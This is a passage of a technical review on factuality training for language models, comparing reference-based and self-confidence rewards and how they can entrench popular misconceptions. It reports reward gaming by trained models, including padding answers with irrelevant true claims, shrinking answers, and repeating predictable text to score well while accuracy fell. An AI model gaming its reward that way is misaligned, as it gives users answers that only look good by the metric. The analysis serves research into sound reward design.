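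Tian and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on relevant, high-quality references, and they chose only people and conditions with Wikipedia pages. A developer working on misconceptions should likewise check, for each question, that the reference supports the correction before using it to rank answers.

### Short, padded and mostly true answers

Ranking answers by their share of supported claims can favour a worse answer even when the reference is perfect. An answer with three correct claims out of three scores 100%, while one with 18 out of 20 scores 90% but tells the user much more. FLAME's model gave shorter, less detailed biographies of obscure people, which is reasonable when it doesn't know much about them. Vagueness is less helpful on the knuckle question, where "Many people crack their knuckles, and the sound comes from the joints" contains no error but doesn't answer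 the question.

An all-or-nothing reward favors short answers more strongly. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being correct, an answer with ten claims is entirely correct 60% of the time, and one with twenty claims 36% of the time. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that the model drifted into very short, uninformative answers when the KL penalty was too weak. A stronger penalty prevented this.

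Rewards that count supported claims encourage padding instead. With $S/(T+1)$, nine supported claims out of ten score 0.82, while 36 out of 40 score 0.88, although both have the same share of supported claims. Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies from their version of the online method. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model said it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the factual part of the reward. The untrained model padded its answers about as often, so the reward failed to discourage existing padding.

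FactTune-FS gives every claim equal weight, which is the more serious problem for misconceptions. Suppose one answer makes nine correct claims about joints and adds that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, so it scores 90%. Another says that knuckle-cracking does no known harm and makes four further claims, one of which gets the date of a study wrong, so it scores 80%. FactTune-FS would rank the first answer higher, and DPO would train the model towards the answer that repeats the myth.

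### Why biographies are a poor test for misconceptions

Lin, Gao and colleagues chose biographies for their first experiments because Wikipedia covers public figures well and most facts about a person are beyond dispute. Those are good reasons for a first test, but they also make biographies unlike myths. Few people share the same wrong belief about an actor's birth year, so a model that gets it wrong is usually inventing a date. The gains on biographies are therefore mostly evidence that the method reduces fabrication.

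Invented dates vary between sampled answers, so many of the 45 pairs for a person will contrast a right date with a wrong one, or an answer that gives a false date with one that gives none. For the knuckle question, two true answers and eight that repeat the myth give 16 pairs that contrast the two. In 28 other pairs, and in all 45 for the goldfish question, both answers contain the myth, so the ranking depends on whatever else they say.

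The medical results are somewhat more relevant to misconceptions, because people hold many false beliefs about health. But a question such as "What are the common symptoms of a stroke?" doesn't invite a popular myth, and Tian and colleagues didn't report separately on claims that people often get wrong.

Results from direct tests on TruthfulQA are mixed. FLAME's answers were closer to the reference answers than the ordinarily trained model's, but only by measures of word overlap, which can stay high even when a "not" reverses the meaning. F-DPO improved multiple-choice accuracy but did not improve written answers on similar measures. The independent comparison found no gain for any of the five methods it tested.

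A developer could adapt the ranking to misconceptions by scoring the claim that answers the question separately from the rest. For the knuckle question, an answer that says cracking causes arthritis would rank below one that doesn't, however many correct facts about joints it contained. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores answers against a prepared checklist of facts, and a checklist for a myth could begin with the correction. The developer would have to write or approve that entry for each misconception, which is much the same work as writing a correction pair. Ranking would still have the advantage of training the model on its own wording and directly against the myth, provided that some of the model's answers are true.

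## Ranking answers by the model's own confidence

A *self-confidence reward* takes the factuality score from the model itself, so developers do not have to make sure that a reference covers each misconception correctly. Researchers have tried three main versions. The first samples several answers and measures how much they agree, the second asks the model how likely an answer is to be true, and the third has the model write a true answer and a false one. All three rely on the assumption that a model is more confident when it is right.

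### Agreement among sampled answers

FactTune-MC is the version of FactTune that doesn't use Wikipedia. Tian and colleagues score an answer as follows.

1. GPT-3.5 splits the answer into atomic claims.
2. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question. "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" becomes "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" The shorter "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" might also draw the answer "basketball", which would make the model look less sure than it is.
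3. Llama-1-7B answers each question 20 times.
4. A simple text comparison groups answers that use the same words, ignoring common ones such as "the".
5. The claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group. The whole answer gets the average score of its claims.

The rest of the training is the same as in FactTune-FS. Llama-1 generates the 20 answers even when Llama-2 is the model being trained, so Llama-2 learns from Llama-1's confidence rather than its own.

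Suppose 14 of the 20 answers give Yo-Yo Ma's birth year as 1955 and six give 1953. The score is 0.7 whichever year the biography gave, because both years lead to the same question. FactTune-MC therefore measures how consistently the model answers the question behind the claim, without checking the claim itself. It rewards biographies that keep to subjects on which the model is consistent. Tian and colleagues intended this, because they wanted the model to bring up facts it was likely to get right. But the method leaves some errors in place. One biography from the trained Llama-1 dates Greta Gerwig's film *Lady Bird* to 2012, five years too early.

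The first version of the paper reported results on 59 people and 50 medical conditions, and the published version reported results on 125 people and 100 conditions. Each table cell shows the result for plain SFT, then for FactTune-MC.

| Model and task | Share correct, first version | Wrong claims per answer | Share correct, published | Wrong claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, biographies | 70.1% → 84.6% | 5.19 → 2.06 | 68.7% → 78.3% | 6.49 → 3.51 |
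| Llama-2, medical | 63.5% → 70.4% | 6.75 → 4.80 | 62.7% → 70.6% | 6.22 → 5.26 |
| Llama-1, biographies | 56.8% → 78.3% | 12.16 → 2.94 | 69.6% → 81.9% | 6.54 → 2.42 |
| Llama-1, medical | 63.0% → 64.2% | 6.31 → 6.88 | 60.0% → 66.8% | 6.86 → 5.56 |

In the first version, Llama-1's medical answers became barely more accurate and contained more errors than before. The increase in errors did not recur in the larger test, so it was probably due to the small sample. The gain on Llama-2 biographies also shrank, from 14.5 points to 9.6, but the method still beat SFT in every comparison.

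Some of the improvement on biographies came from the models writing less. In the published results, Llama-1's correct claims fell from 13.5 to 9.7 per biography, while its medical answers gained correct claims. Llama-2-Chat benefited much less. On medical questions, its accuracy rose by less than a percentage point, and its errors rose from 6.7 to 7.2 per answer.

Tian and colleagues also tried a score called expected confidence. If the model gives answer $i$ with probability $p_i$, and that answer is correct with the same probability, the chance of a correct answer is

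$$\text{EC}=\sum_i p_i^2$$

For the two birth years, this score is $0.7^2+0.3^2=0.58$. It worked about as well as the largest-group score. Using GPT-3.5 to match answers by meaning worked slightly worse than comparing their words, perhaps because GPT-3.5's mistakes were less predictable.

### Asking the model whether an answer is true

In *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) had the model judge each answer directly. The prompt contains a question and a proposed answer, followed by two options, "A. True" and "B. False". The score, written $p(\text{True})$, is the probability the model assigns to "A".

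Because $p(\text{True})$ is computed for each answer, it can distinguish the truth from a myth, which FactTune-MC can't do when both lead to the same question. A model that usually blames knuckle-cracking for arthritis might still give "it does no known harm" a higher $p(\text{True})$ than the myth, since recognising a correct answer is often easier than producing one.

For short answers, the model generated 30 candidates per question. Zhang, Peng and colleagues ranked them by the model's confidence and marked the top 30% as preferred for Llama-1-7B and the top half for Llama-2-7B, then trained each model with DPO. For biographies, they averaged $p(\text{True})$ over the atomic claims in each one.

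The untuned models were overconfident, so the researchers first trained the evaluator, in a step they call self-knowledge tuning. They took 49,862 questions from Wikipedia and 32,500 from BIG-bench and sampled 30 answers to each. A separate language model compared every answer with the known correct one, the gold answer, and labelled it true or false. This produced about 2.5 million examples. The loss on each example is

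$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\log\pi(r_+)-\log\pi(r_-)\big)=-\log\frac{\pi(r_+)}{\pi(r_+)+\pi(r_-)}$$

where $\pi$ is the evaluator, $r_+$ is the right verdict and $r_-$ the wrong one. The second form shows that this is ordinary cross-entropy on a true-or-false label. If the evaluator can't tell a group of answers apart, its loss is lowest when $p(\text{True})$ equals the share of them that are correct.

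For this reason, the training data keeps repeated answers. *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (2025), a later thesis on the method, reports that removing duplicates made the evaluator underconfident in most of its range. This is likely because models repeat correct answers more often than wrong ones, so removing duplicates makes the model look less accurate than it is.

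Zhang, Peng and colleagues describe the method as relying solely on the model's internal knowledge. This is true of the ranking step, which needs no reference, but the evaluator was trained on millions of outside labels to identify reliable answers, so "self-evaluation with supervised tuning" would be a fairer description.

Those labels may have covered misconceptions, which matters because the evaluator would then have trained on labelled myths before the test on TruthfulQA. BIG-bench includes a set of common misconceptions, which Joshi and colleagues used to test Alpaca. The evaluator's BIG-bench questions came from 17 multiple-choice tasks, which aren't named in the paper or the thesis, so it's unclear whether that set was among them.

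The table shows Llama-2-7B's results on TruthfulQA. For the second row, the researchers replaced $p(\text{True})$ with agreement, treating the largest group of matching answers as preferred and all others as rejected.

| How the answers were ranked | Multiple choice | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.9% | 50.4% | 88.2% | 39.0% |
| Largest matching group | 42.5% | 44.4% | 97.8% | 42.3% |
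| Untuned self-evaluation | 43.2% | 44.5% | 94.9% | 41.1% |
| Tuned self-evaluation | 44.1% | 55.1% | 98.1% | 53.4% |

The paper reports a multiple-choice gain of roughly 13%, which matches the method's lead over DoLa, a rival method that compares the predictions of a model's layers as it writes. The gain over the untrained models was larger, at 15 points for Llama-2 and 20 for Llama-1 (from 25.6% to 45.5%).

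The multiple-choice figures overstate the method's benefit, though. The training candidates were the benchmark's own answer options, so they always included the true answer, even for questions where the model would never have produced it. The trained models also chose the option with the highest $p(\text{True})$, while the untrained ones chose the option whose text they assigned the highest probability. Untrained Llama-2 scored 32.6% on nearly the same questions when it used $p(\text{True})$, so the change in selection method probably accounts for a few of the 15 points.

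Written answers are a better guide to what a user would see. There, only the tuned evaluator made Llama-2 more truthful, and by less than five points. The two methods without gold labels lowered truthfulness by about six points. Some of that drop is harmless, since the trained models declined fewer questions and TruthfulQA counts "no comment" as true. Still, their share of true and informative answers rose by only two or three points, compared with 14 for the tuned evaluator. Most of the benefit on written answers therefore seems to depend on the outside labels. (Llama-1 was more truthful after training with any of these methods.)

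Even the tuned evaluator was poor at recognising myths. Its AUROC for telling correct answers from wrong ones was 0.59 on TruthfulQA, up from 0.51 before tuning. On CommonSenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, it was 0.85, up from 0.80. When Zhang, Peng and colleagues read 100 of the trained model's remaining errors, superstitions and going along with a false assumption were two of the five hardest types. For example, when asked what link Andrew Wakefield's paper had confirmed, the model answered that it was the one between the MMR vaccine and autism.

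More recent work also combines signals from inside and outside the model. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* describes its rewards as derived entirely from the base model's knowledge, but before training starts, it uses retrieval to build its checklist of facts from the base model's answers. As with the tuned evaluator, the outside check still happens, but at an earlier step. This saves time because the method doesn't need to search during training. The method also improves scores on FActScore and VeriScore.

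### Having the model write both answers

*GRATH* (Chen, Song and Li, 2024), short for gradual self-truthifying, prompts the model for "a correct answer and an incorrect answer" to each question and treats the first as preferred, without using a numerical score. The method depends on the model's attempt at a true answer being true more often than its attempt at a false one.

The questions come from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and GRATH does not use the answers supplied with them. Six solved examples in the prompt show the model the format. After discarding badly formatted replies, the researchers had 1,092 pairs and trained the model on them with DPO. The trained model then rewrote the correct answers while the incorrect ones stayed the same, and the researchers ran DPO a second time.

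| Model | TruthfulQA, one true option | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 30.2 → 54.7 | 48.1 → 46.9 | 78.5 → 79.6 | 52.7 → 57.8 |
| Llama-2-Chat 13B | 28.0 → 44.7 | 54.6 → 52.6 | 81.9 → 83.9 | 59.1 → 65.9 |
| Zephyr 7B | 42.2 → 53.9 | 60.7 → 51.4 | 84.4 → 81.6 | 62.5 → 65.0 |

The trained 7B Llama beat every open model in Chen, Song and Li's comparison, including several with 70 billion parameters. The Llama models roughly kept their other abilities, but Zephyr, another chat model of the time, lost more than nine points on MMLU while gaining under twelve on TruthfulQA. That contradicts the paper's claim that the method doesn't compromise other abilities. Such losses may be common. In *Self-Memory Alignment*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that earlier methods for reducing factual errors often made models less helpful and less capable in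 general, and carried over poorly from one kind of factual task to another. Their method improved scores on all seven benchmarks they used.

Whether GRATH made the models more truthful is less clear. When Chen, Song and Li trained the 7B Llama with DPO on the answers supplied with ARC-Challenge, it reached only 36.7% on TruthfulQA, and the same training lowered Zephyr's score by about four points. Greater accuracy can't explain why the model's own answers worked so much better than checked ones, since some of the "correct" answers GRATH trained on were wrong, sometimes in both rounds. The researchers suggest that the model learns from the difference between the two answers in a pair, not from the truth of the preferred one.

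Style is probably a large part of that difference. The six solved examples came from TruthfulQA's own standard prompt, and one of them answers a question about the square root of banana with "I have no comment" rather than a number. In a smaller comparison, examples from a different benchmark gave worse results. In another, the researchers trained on TruthfulQA's answers after rewriting them in Shakespearean style, and scores fell as the rewriting became heavier. A model can evidently gain on this test by learning the style of its true answers, as Namjoo and colleagues' work on surface features also suggests. Chen, Song and Li tested TruthfulQA only as multiple choice, so their results don't show whether the trained models would repeat fewer myths when writing their own answers.

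Accuracy on TruthfulQA usually peaked after three or four rounds of DPO and then fell, as did scores on the other benchmarks. By then the model gave sensible text such low probabilities that one of the TruthfulQA scores could not be calculated. Keeping the original model as DPO's reference throughout prevented this collapse over ten rounds, but the gains were slower and smaller.

### When confidence tracks correctness

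Tian and colleagues justify FactTune-MC by citing evidence that large language models are *well calibrated*. A perfectly calibrated model satisfies

$$\Pr(\text{correct}\mid\text{confidence}=p)=p$$

so that 70% of the claims it holds with 70% confidence are true. Ranking answers requires less than this. The confidence numbers can all be too high, as long as true claims tend to get higher ones than false claims.

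Calibration is an average over many claims, so a well-calibrated model can still be confident in misconceptions. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims with 95% confidence and 950 are true. It is perfectly calibrated at that level, but all 50 false claims could be popular myths.

The invented counts for the four questions sorted earlier show the same problem. The model's answers agree 98% of the time on the truth about the Great Wall and 95% of the time on the goldfish myth, so agreement barely separates the two, though it does correctly mark the birthday answer as a guess. On the knuckle question, the model gives the myth 75% of the time, the truth 20% and something else 5%. Its expected confidence is $0.75^2+0.20^2+0.05^2\approx0.61$, about three times its real chance of being correct. GRATH could do worse on the goldfish question. When asked for one correct and one incorrect answer, the model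 might give "a few seconds" as correct and "several months" as incorrect, and DPO would train it against the truth.

The assumption that confidence indicates accuracy holds best for fabrication. When a model doesn't know a fact, its guesses usually vary, and when it has learned one from many consistent sources, its answers agree. Biographies consist mostly of such facts. In the published results for Llama-1, ranking by confidence did as well as ranking by Wikipedia on biographies (81.9% against 81.2%) but worse on medical answers (66.8% against 74.6%). Popular false beliefs about health may be one reason, although medical claims are also harder to turn into clear questions.

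Larger models don't clearly solve the problem, since they make about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones. Tan and colleagues tested four types of error-detection method on these errors, and all four performed poorly. Detection improved when they added information from a second model's activations, but this should help less with myths that both models learned from the same web pages.

Developers also use agreement to filter answers after training, with the same weakness. One method used for comparison in *Do I Really Know?* (2026) keeps the model's greedy answer if at least half of its sampled answers support it, and otherwise declines to answer. The judge that assesses this support is instructed to ignore whether the answers are correct. The arthritis myth, with 75% agreement, would usually pass this filter.

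Before training, a developer can test whether the model's confidence separates true answers from false ones. They could take a few hundred misconceptions with known answers, have the model score the true and false answers to each, and calculate the AUROC. A result near the 0.51 of untuned Llama-2 would mean the ranking is close to random. In that case, a confidence reward could still reduce invented details in ordinary answers, but the developer should leave the misconceptions out of the confidence-ranked pairs and use checked corrections for them.

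## Why confidence rewards can strengthen confident errors

If a model is more confident in a myth than in the truth, a self-confidence reward trains it towards the myth. The result is *entrenchment*, in which training makes an error the model already favoured more probable. The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective gives the size of this effect: training multiplies the old probability of an answer with reward $r$ by $e^{r/\beta}$.

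### How a myth's lead grows

Suppose the model gives only two answers to a question, and the reward for each is its share of the model's samples. Let $m$ and $t$ be the probabilities of the myth and the truth before a round of training, and $m'$ and $t'$ their probabilities afterwards. Dividing the solution for the myth by the solution for the truth and taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{m'}{t'}=\log\frac{m}{t}+\frac{m-t}{\beta}$$

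Whichever answer leads moves further ahead, and a bigger lead produces a bigger increase in the next round.

If $m=0.70$, $t=0.30$ and $\beta=0.5$, the myth's lead is 0.40. Dividing this by $\beta$ gives an increase of 0.8 in the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 2.23. The myth's odds rise from 2.33 to 5.19, and its probability rises to 0.84. If the developer samples the new model and trains again from there, the lead is 0.68 and the myth's probability reaches 0.95.

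The table follows the truth instead, with the same $\beta$ throughout.

| Reward | Truth at the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of samples | 30% | 16% | 5% |
| 1 for the commonest answer, 0 for others | 30% | 5% | under 1% |
| 1 for the truth, from a reference | 30% | 76% | 96% |
| Share of samples, with the truth ahead | 70% | 84% | 95% |

The rule does not depend on which answer is true, so it helps when the model initially gives the truth a higher probability than the myth, and does equal harm when the myth starts out more probable. With two answers, the rule reinforces whichever one starts above 50%.

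The second row is a *majority-vote reward*, which does not depend on how close the vote was. An answer with 51% of the samples gets the same boost as one with 99%, and a single round raises the first answer's share from 51% to 88%.

On the knuckle question, the model initially gives the myth 75% of the time and the truth 20%. One round of training with the share reward cuts the truth to about 8%, and a second cuts it to under 2%. The chance that ten samples include at least one true answer then falls to about 17%, from 89% before training. Entrenching the myth therefore leaves few true answers for a developer to use in later preference training.

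These figures assume that each round measures the KL penalty from the newest model. If the penalty is always measured from the original model while the shares keep updating, the myth's share levels off at about 93%. But the main label-free experiments described below use no KL penalty, so the formula predicts the direction of their training better than its speed. DPO can also move the model further toward the myth than the formula predicts, because it uses only the ranking. If the myth ranks higher in every pair that contrasts the two answers, widening the gap between them always lowers the loss.

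FactTune-MC mostly avoids this effect, because it usually gives the myth and the truth the same score.

### Why misconceptions are the hard case

Fabricated answers tend to scatter, which limits how much a share reward can entrench any one of them. The model's most common guess at Adam Kalai's birthday was 3 July, with 7% of the samples. Its odds relative to a date with 1% grow by a factor of only 1.13 per round. The goldfish myth starts at 95%, and the samples contain no correct answer for the reward to strengthen.

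Agreement between sampled answers barely helps detect such errors. Tan and colleagues tested semantic entropy, a score that groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread, on four models and two question sets. When the wrong answers varied between samples, its AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was 0.82 to 0.92. When the model repeated the same wrong answer every time, the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, about as good as guessing or worse. The AUROC of $p(\text{True})$, the probability the model gives when asked whether an answer is true, fell less, from 0.67–0.85 to 0.53–0.75. This makes $p(\text{True})$ the safer basis for a reward on misconceptions, although it would hardly help at an AUROC near 0.53.

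Drawing more samples doesn't solve the problem, because it gives a more precise estimate of which answer the model prefers without showing whether that answer is wrong. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how much agreement on wrong answers comes from a stable preference for one wrong answer to each question. They estimated the model's preferences on each question from some runs and used them to predict the agreement in others. These preferences accounted for nearly all the agreement in five recent open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, tested on hard science and maths questions. For GPT-4.1, they accounted for 81–93% on multiple-choice science questions and 59–78% on open maths problems.

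Majority voting removes much of the protection that scattered guesses provide. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on four maths problems, one at a time, rewarding it for matching the most common of 1,024 sampled answers. The leading answer to each problem began with 7–15% of the samples. It never lost its lead, and after 50 steps it had at least 98.5%. A vote could amplify a guess about a birthday in the same way. At $\beta=0.5$, if 3 July kept winning, its share would rise from 7% to 36% after one round and 80% after two. The model would then repeat an invented date as consistently as it repeats a popular myth.

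### Training until the model collapses

Most research on these rewards uses maths problems, because a program can check the final answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from such a check. The unsupervised version replaces the check with a signal from the model itself, such as a vote among its own answers.

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 problems. The model answered each problem eight times, and answers that matched the majority earned the reward. For comparison, they trained a second copy with the correct answers. At first the model trained on majority votes did as well as the second copy on three sets of competition problems, and sometimes better. Later its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. They adjusted the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples, but even the most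 stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

*Certainty rewards*, which use the model's token probabilities instead of a vote, failed in other ways. One rewarded the probability of the whole answer. Every extra token lowers that probability, so the model learned to write very short answers. Two others rewarded low average uncertainty per token, which the model could achieve by repeating predictable text. Voting and a reward called self-certainty, which measures how far the next-token probabilities are from uniform, declined most slowly.

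Wrong labels seem to be the main cause of the collapse under voting. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on the same problems. The accuracy of the voted labels fell steadily before test performance dropped sharply. This is the loop the formula predicts, in which a wrong vote makes the error more common among the next samples, which makes the next vote more likely to be wrong.

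To test this explanation, they masked the wrong labels by giving zero weight to every problem on which the vote was incorrect. Training then remained stable. Because the correct votes stayed in the training data, this is good evidence that the errors caused the collapse. But masking requires the correct answers, so a developer without them can't use it as a remedy.

He and colleagues also used a certainty reward to train separately on each of 25 maths problems. On 22 of them, the model's greedy answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became surer of it. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. When an answer changed to right, the sample with the highest reward had usually been correct even though the greedy answer was wrong. This can happen because a certainty reward scores each piece of text rather than counting final answers, as a vote does.

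Collapse also depended on the amount of data. In runs of 600 steps, training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. The researchers suggest that a small set changes the model only locally. In an extreme case, they trained on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps the majority answer was still wrong on all 32, but the model's scores on two competition tests had improved.

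That result is worrying because a developer who trained a model on a few dozen myths this way could entrench all of them while general benchmark scores improved. The developer would notice only by testing the model on those myths.

In label-free training with settings chosen to speed up collapse, seven models lasted between 14 and 195 steps before collapsing. The models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training with correct answers. He and colleagues conclude that what a model already knows limits what it can gain from rewards taken from the model itself. They still recommend such rewards for adapting a model to a small set of test problems, where collapse is less likely.

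### When wrong votes cancel out

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) give a more favourable account of voting in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. They argue that studying one question at a time is misleading, because each training step adds up the updates from a batch of questions and applies the total to shared weights. With 64 to 128 questions in a batch, a question's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. A wrong vote therefore has little effect on its own question, but wrong votes on many questions could do harm by pushing the weights in the same direction.

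Write each question's update as a vector $v_i$, with typical length $s$ and average pairwise alignment $\rho$. For a batch of $B$ questions,

$$\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{B}v_i\Big\|^2=Bs^2\big(1+(B-1)\rho\big)$$

The length of the vectors' sum grows with $\sqrt{B}$ if they are unrelated ($\rho = 0$), but eventually with $B$ if they share a direction. So in a large enough batch, errors with no common direction become negligible compared with correct updates that share one, however many labels are wrong.

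Wilson and colleagues measured this on maths problems with five models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They calculated the updates that votes and correct answers would produce from the same samples, then compared their directions by cosine similarity. After they corrected for the limited number of questions, the estimated similarity was between 0.997 and 1.013 (an estimate can exceed 1, although the true value can't). In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority was wrong on 76 questions, but they estimate that the batch update still made the correct answer more likely on 82% of these.

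They then flipped some of the correct labels, either at random or by a rule that marked the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as correct. Both versions flipped the same share of labels. The table shows how similar each resulting update was to the update from the original labels for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| Share of labels flipped | At random | By answer length |
|---|---|---|
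| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random errors only weakened the update, but errors that followed a common rule changed its direction. At a 30% rate of these rule-based errors, the model was moving slightly away from the correct direction.

Voting also helped in training. After 20 steps, Qwen3-4B-Base had the right majority answer on 13 of 66 hard test problems where the majority had been wrong, about three times as many as repeated sampling would produce by chance. The model hadn't trained on those problems, so it must have improved through training on other problems. On the full test set, training with votes raised the accuracy of the majority answer from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training with correct answers raised it to 84.5%.

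This is strong evidence against a simple version of the entrenchment argument, in which every wrong vote strengthens its own error. It doesn't contradict the collapse results, because 20 steps fall within the early period when voting works. Wilson and colleagues also found that the errors added up slightly faster over nine successive steps than unrelated errors would. They acknowledge that similar updates at each step don't guarantee similar models at the end.

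### Whether errors about misconceptions would cancel

Wilson and colleagues expect votes to fail on widely held misconceptions, where errors recur across many questions, but they didn't test this. Updates from different myths may partly cancel. Arthritis and goldfish, for example, have little to do with each other, so the parts of the updates that concern their content should be mostly unrelated.

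The errors may still share a bias toward the popular answer. Suppose the model answers the knuckle question eight times, giving the myth six times and the truth twice. Under GRPO, which these experiments use, correct labels give each true answer an advantage (its reward relative to the group) of +1.73 and each myth −0.58. If a majority vote supplies the labels instead, the signs flip, so each true answer gets −1.73 and each myth +0.58.

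If every question pushed the model equally hard along one shared direction between truth and popular belief, the net push from a batch would be the share of questions where the model favours the truth minus the share where it favours the myth. If it favoured the myth on 40% of questions, it would still move towards the truth, at a fifth of full strength. At 60%, it would move towards the myths. In a training set built from myths that the model repeats, the share is likely to be well above 60%.

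Training Alpaca on false answers about some myths made it far less truthful about others, which suggests that such a direction exists. Adding ordinary questions might not help, because training Alpaca on correct trivia answers also made it less truthful about myths. Cancellation therefore seems plausible when a few myths are scattered through a large, varied batch, but unlikely when most of the batch is myths.

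No published experiment seems to have settled this directly by training a model on votes or confidence scores and separately tracking the factual questions where the model favors the myth and those where it favors the truth. The closest result for a vote comes from Zhang, Peng and colleagues, who found that Llama-2-7B became less truthful when they ranked its answers by agreement. They didn't report whether its answers got worse on the questions that already drew a myth.

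A different label-free method has done much better on misconceptions. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label the answer options in TruthfulQA as true or false without any outside labels. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for the set of labels $D$ with the highest score

$$U(D)=\alpha\,P(D)-I(D)$$

Here $P(D)$ measures how well the model predicts each label from all the others, $I(D)$ counts contradictions such as two incompatible answers both labelled true, and $\alpha$ sets their relative weight. The search starts with a few random labels, adds more one at a time, and can revise earlier ones.

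Fine-tuning Llama 3 70B on these labels matched fine-tuning it on the correct ones, while the 8B version did moderately worse. ICM may succeed because it compares questions with each other, so a label that fits the pattern of the rest can override the model's initial judgment of a single myth. But the benchmark supplied the answers, including the true ones, so the model only had to judge them and didn't have to produce the truth itself.

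The most predictable pattern also isn't always truth, since labels that marked whatever most people believe as "true" would be coherent too. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested related methods on political statements from PolitiFact, using Llama 3.1 8B. Most methods separated the statements by political leaning rather than by truth. Combining several predictors, or adding labelled examples from an easier task, helped only partly. ICM's success on TruthfulQA is encouraging, but a developer shouldn't assume it will extend to a new collection of myths without checking some of the labels.

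### Freezing the scorer

One way to interrupt the loop is to compute confidence only once, from the original model. In the example where the myth starts at 70%, its lead then adds 0.8 to the log-odds each round instead of a growing amount. The myth still rises to 84%, 92% and 96% if each round continues training from the newest model. It stops at 84% only if the KL penalty also stays tied to the original model.

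Experiments on maths give little support for freezing. He and colleagues sampled answers to 1,024 problems once, then used the votes from those samples as the reward for 1,024 updates. The model came to agree with the votes completely, and its accuracy on three competition tests fell to zero. They chose extreme settings to test their theory, so the result isn't typical, but it shows a fixed reward can still ruin a model. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the frozen starting model were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but delivered far less of the correct update.

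A frozen scorer prevents new errors from entering the labels but keeps the old ones. It is useful mainly when a developer has checked that the original model scores the truth above the myth.

### Using other models as scorers

A second model could catch errors that only the first makes, but not myths that both have learned. Using Llama 3.1 70B as the second model raised the AUROC of Tan and colleagues' detector for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.83 to 0.88 on repeated science errors.

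Adding more models gives less protection than it would if their errors were independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared ten language models acting as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. At that correlation, the ten judges were equivalent to about $10/(1+9\times0.21)\approx3.5$ independent ones. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

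In a multiple-choice test in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This agreement would probably be lower on open questions, because the test offered only a few wrong options. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4%, but it was often outvoted. For a popular myth, one strong model with access to good sources is likely to be a better scorer than a group of models without them.

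### Mixing confidence with an outside check

A developer could add the two kinds of reward together, so that each answer earns its share of the samples plus a bonus $w$ if a reference supports it. The log-odds of the truth over the myth then change by

$$\frac{w-(m-t)}{\beta}$$

The truth becomes more likely only if the bonus is larger than the myth's lead. With the myth at 70% and the truth at 30%, a bonus of 0.2 is too small, and the myth grows to 78%. A bonus of 1 always outweighs the lead, but it raises the truth only to 59% in one round, compared with 76% when the reward uses the reference alone. Adding confidence therefore weakens the correction where the reference is reliable. If the reference doesn't cover a question, confidence determines the result, and a myth can grow as before.

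Confidence is better used to choose which answers to check than to set the reward. *JURY-RL* (2026) selects one candidate answer to a maths problem by a vote among the model's answers, then uses a formal proof check to determine the reward. Checking one answer per question takes much less work than checking every sample. A version for facts could search for evidence on the most common answer and withhold the reward if reliable sources contradicted it.

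It is hard to decide how to reward answers when the check is inconclusive. *JURY-RL* argues that rewarding the majority answer anyway would bring back the original problem, while giving every answer a reward of zero would leave the model nothing to learn from. When the goal is to remove misconceptions, it is acceptable for the model to learn nothing from a doubtful question, and the developer can return to it with better sources.

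Having a model check its own answers works best when the answers are hard to find but easy to verify. He et al. showed this with an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model's judgments of its own solutions became less accurate at first and then recovered, while the solutions kept improving. A claim about goldfish has no similarly easy check, so a model that believes the myth can't work out the truth by rereading its answer.

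### Aiming outside labels at confident answers

Correct labels for a small share of the questions can prevent much of the damage if the developer chooses those questions well. Wang and colleagues labelled 20% of their maths problems. Their method, CARE, trains a small classifier during the run to predict whether each vote is correct. CARE keeps the votes that seem most reliable, requests correct answers where a wrong vote would mislead training most, and drops the remaining problems, which made up 55–70% of each batch in these runs.

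The table gives average scores on six maths tests. In the two middle rows, votes supplied the labels for the other 80% of problems.

| Labels used in training | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
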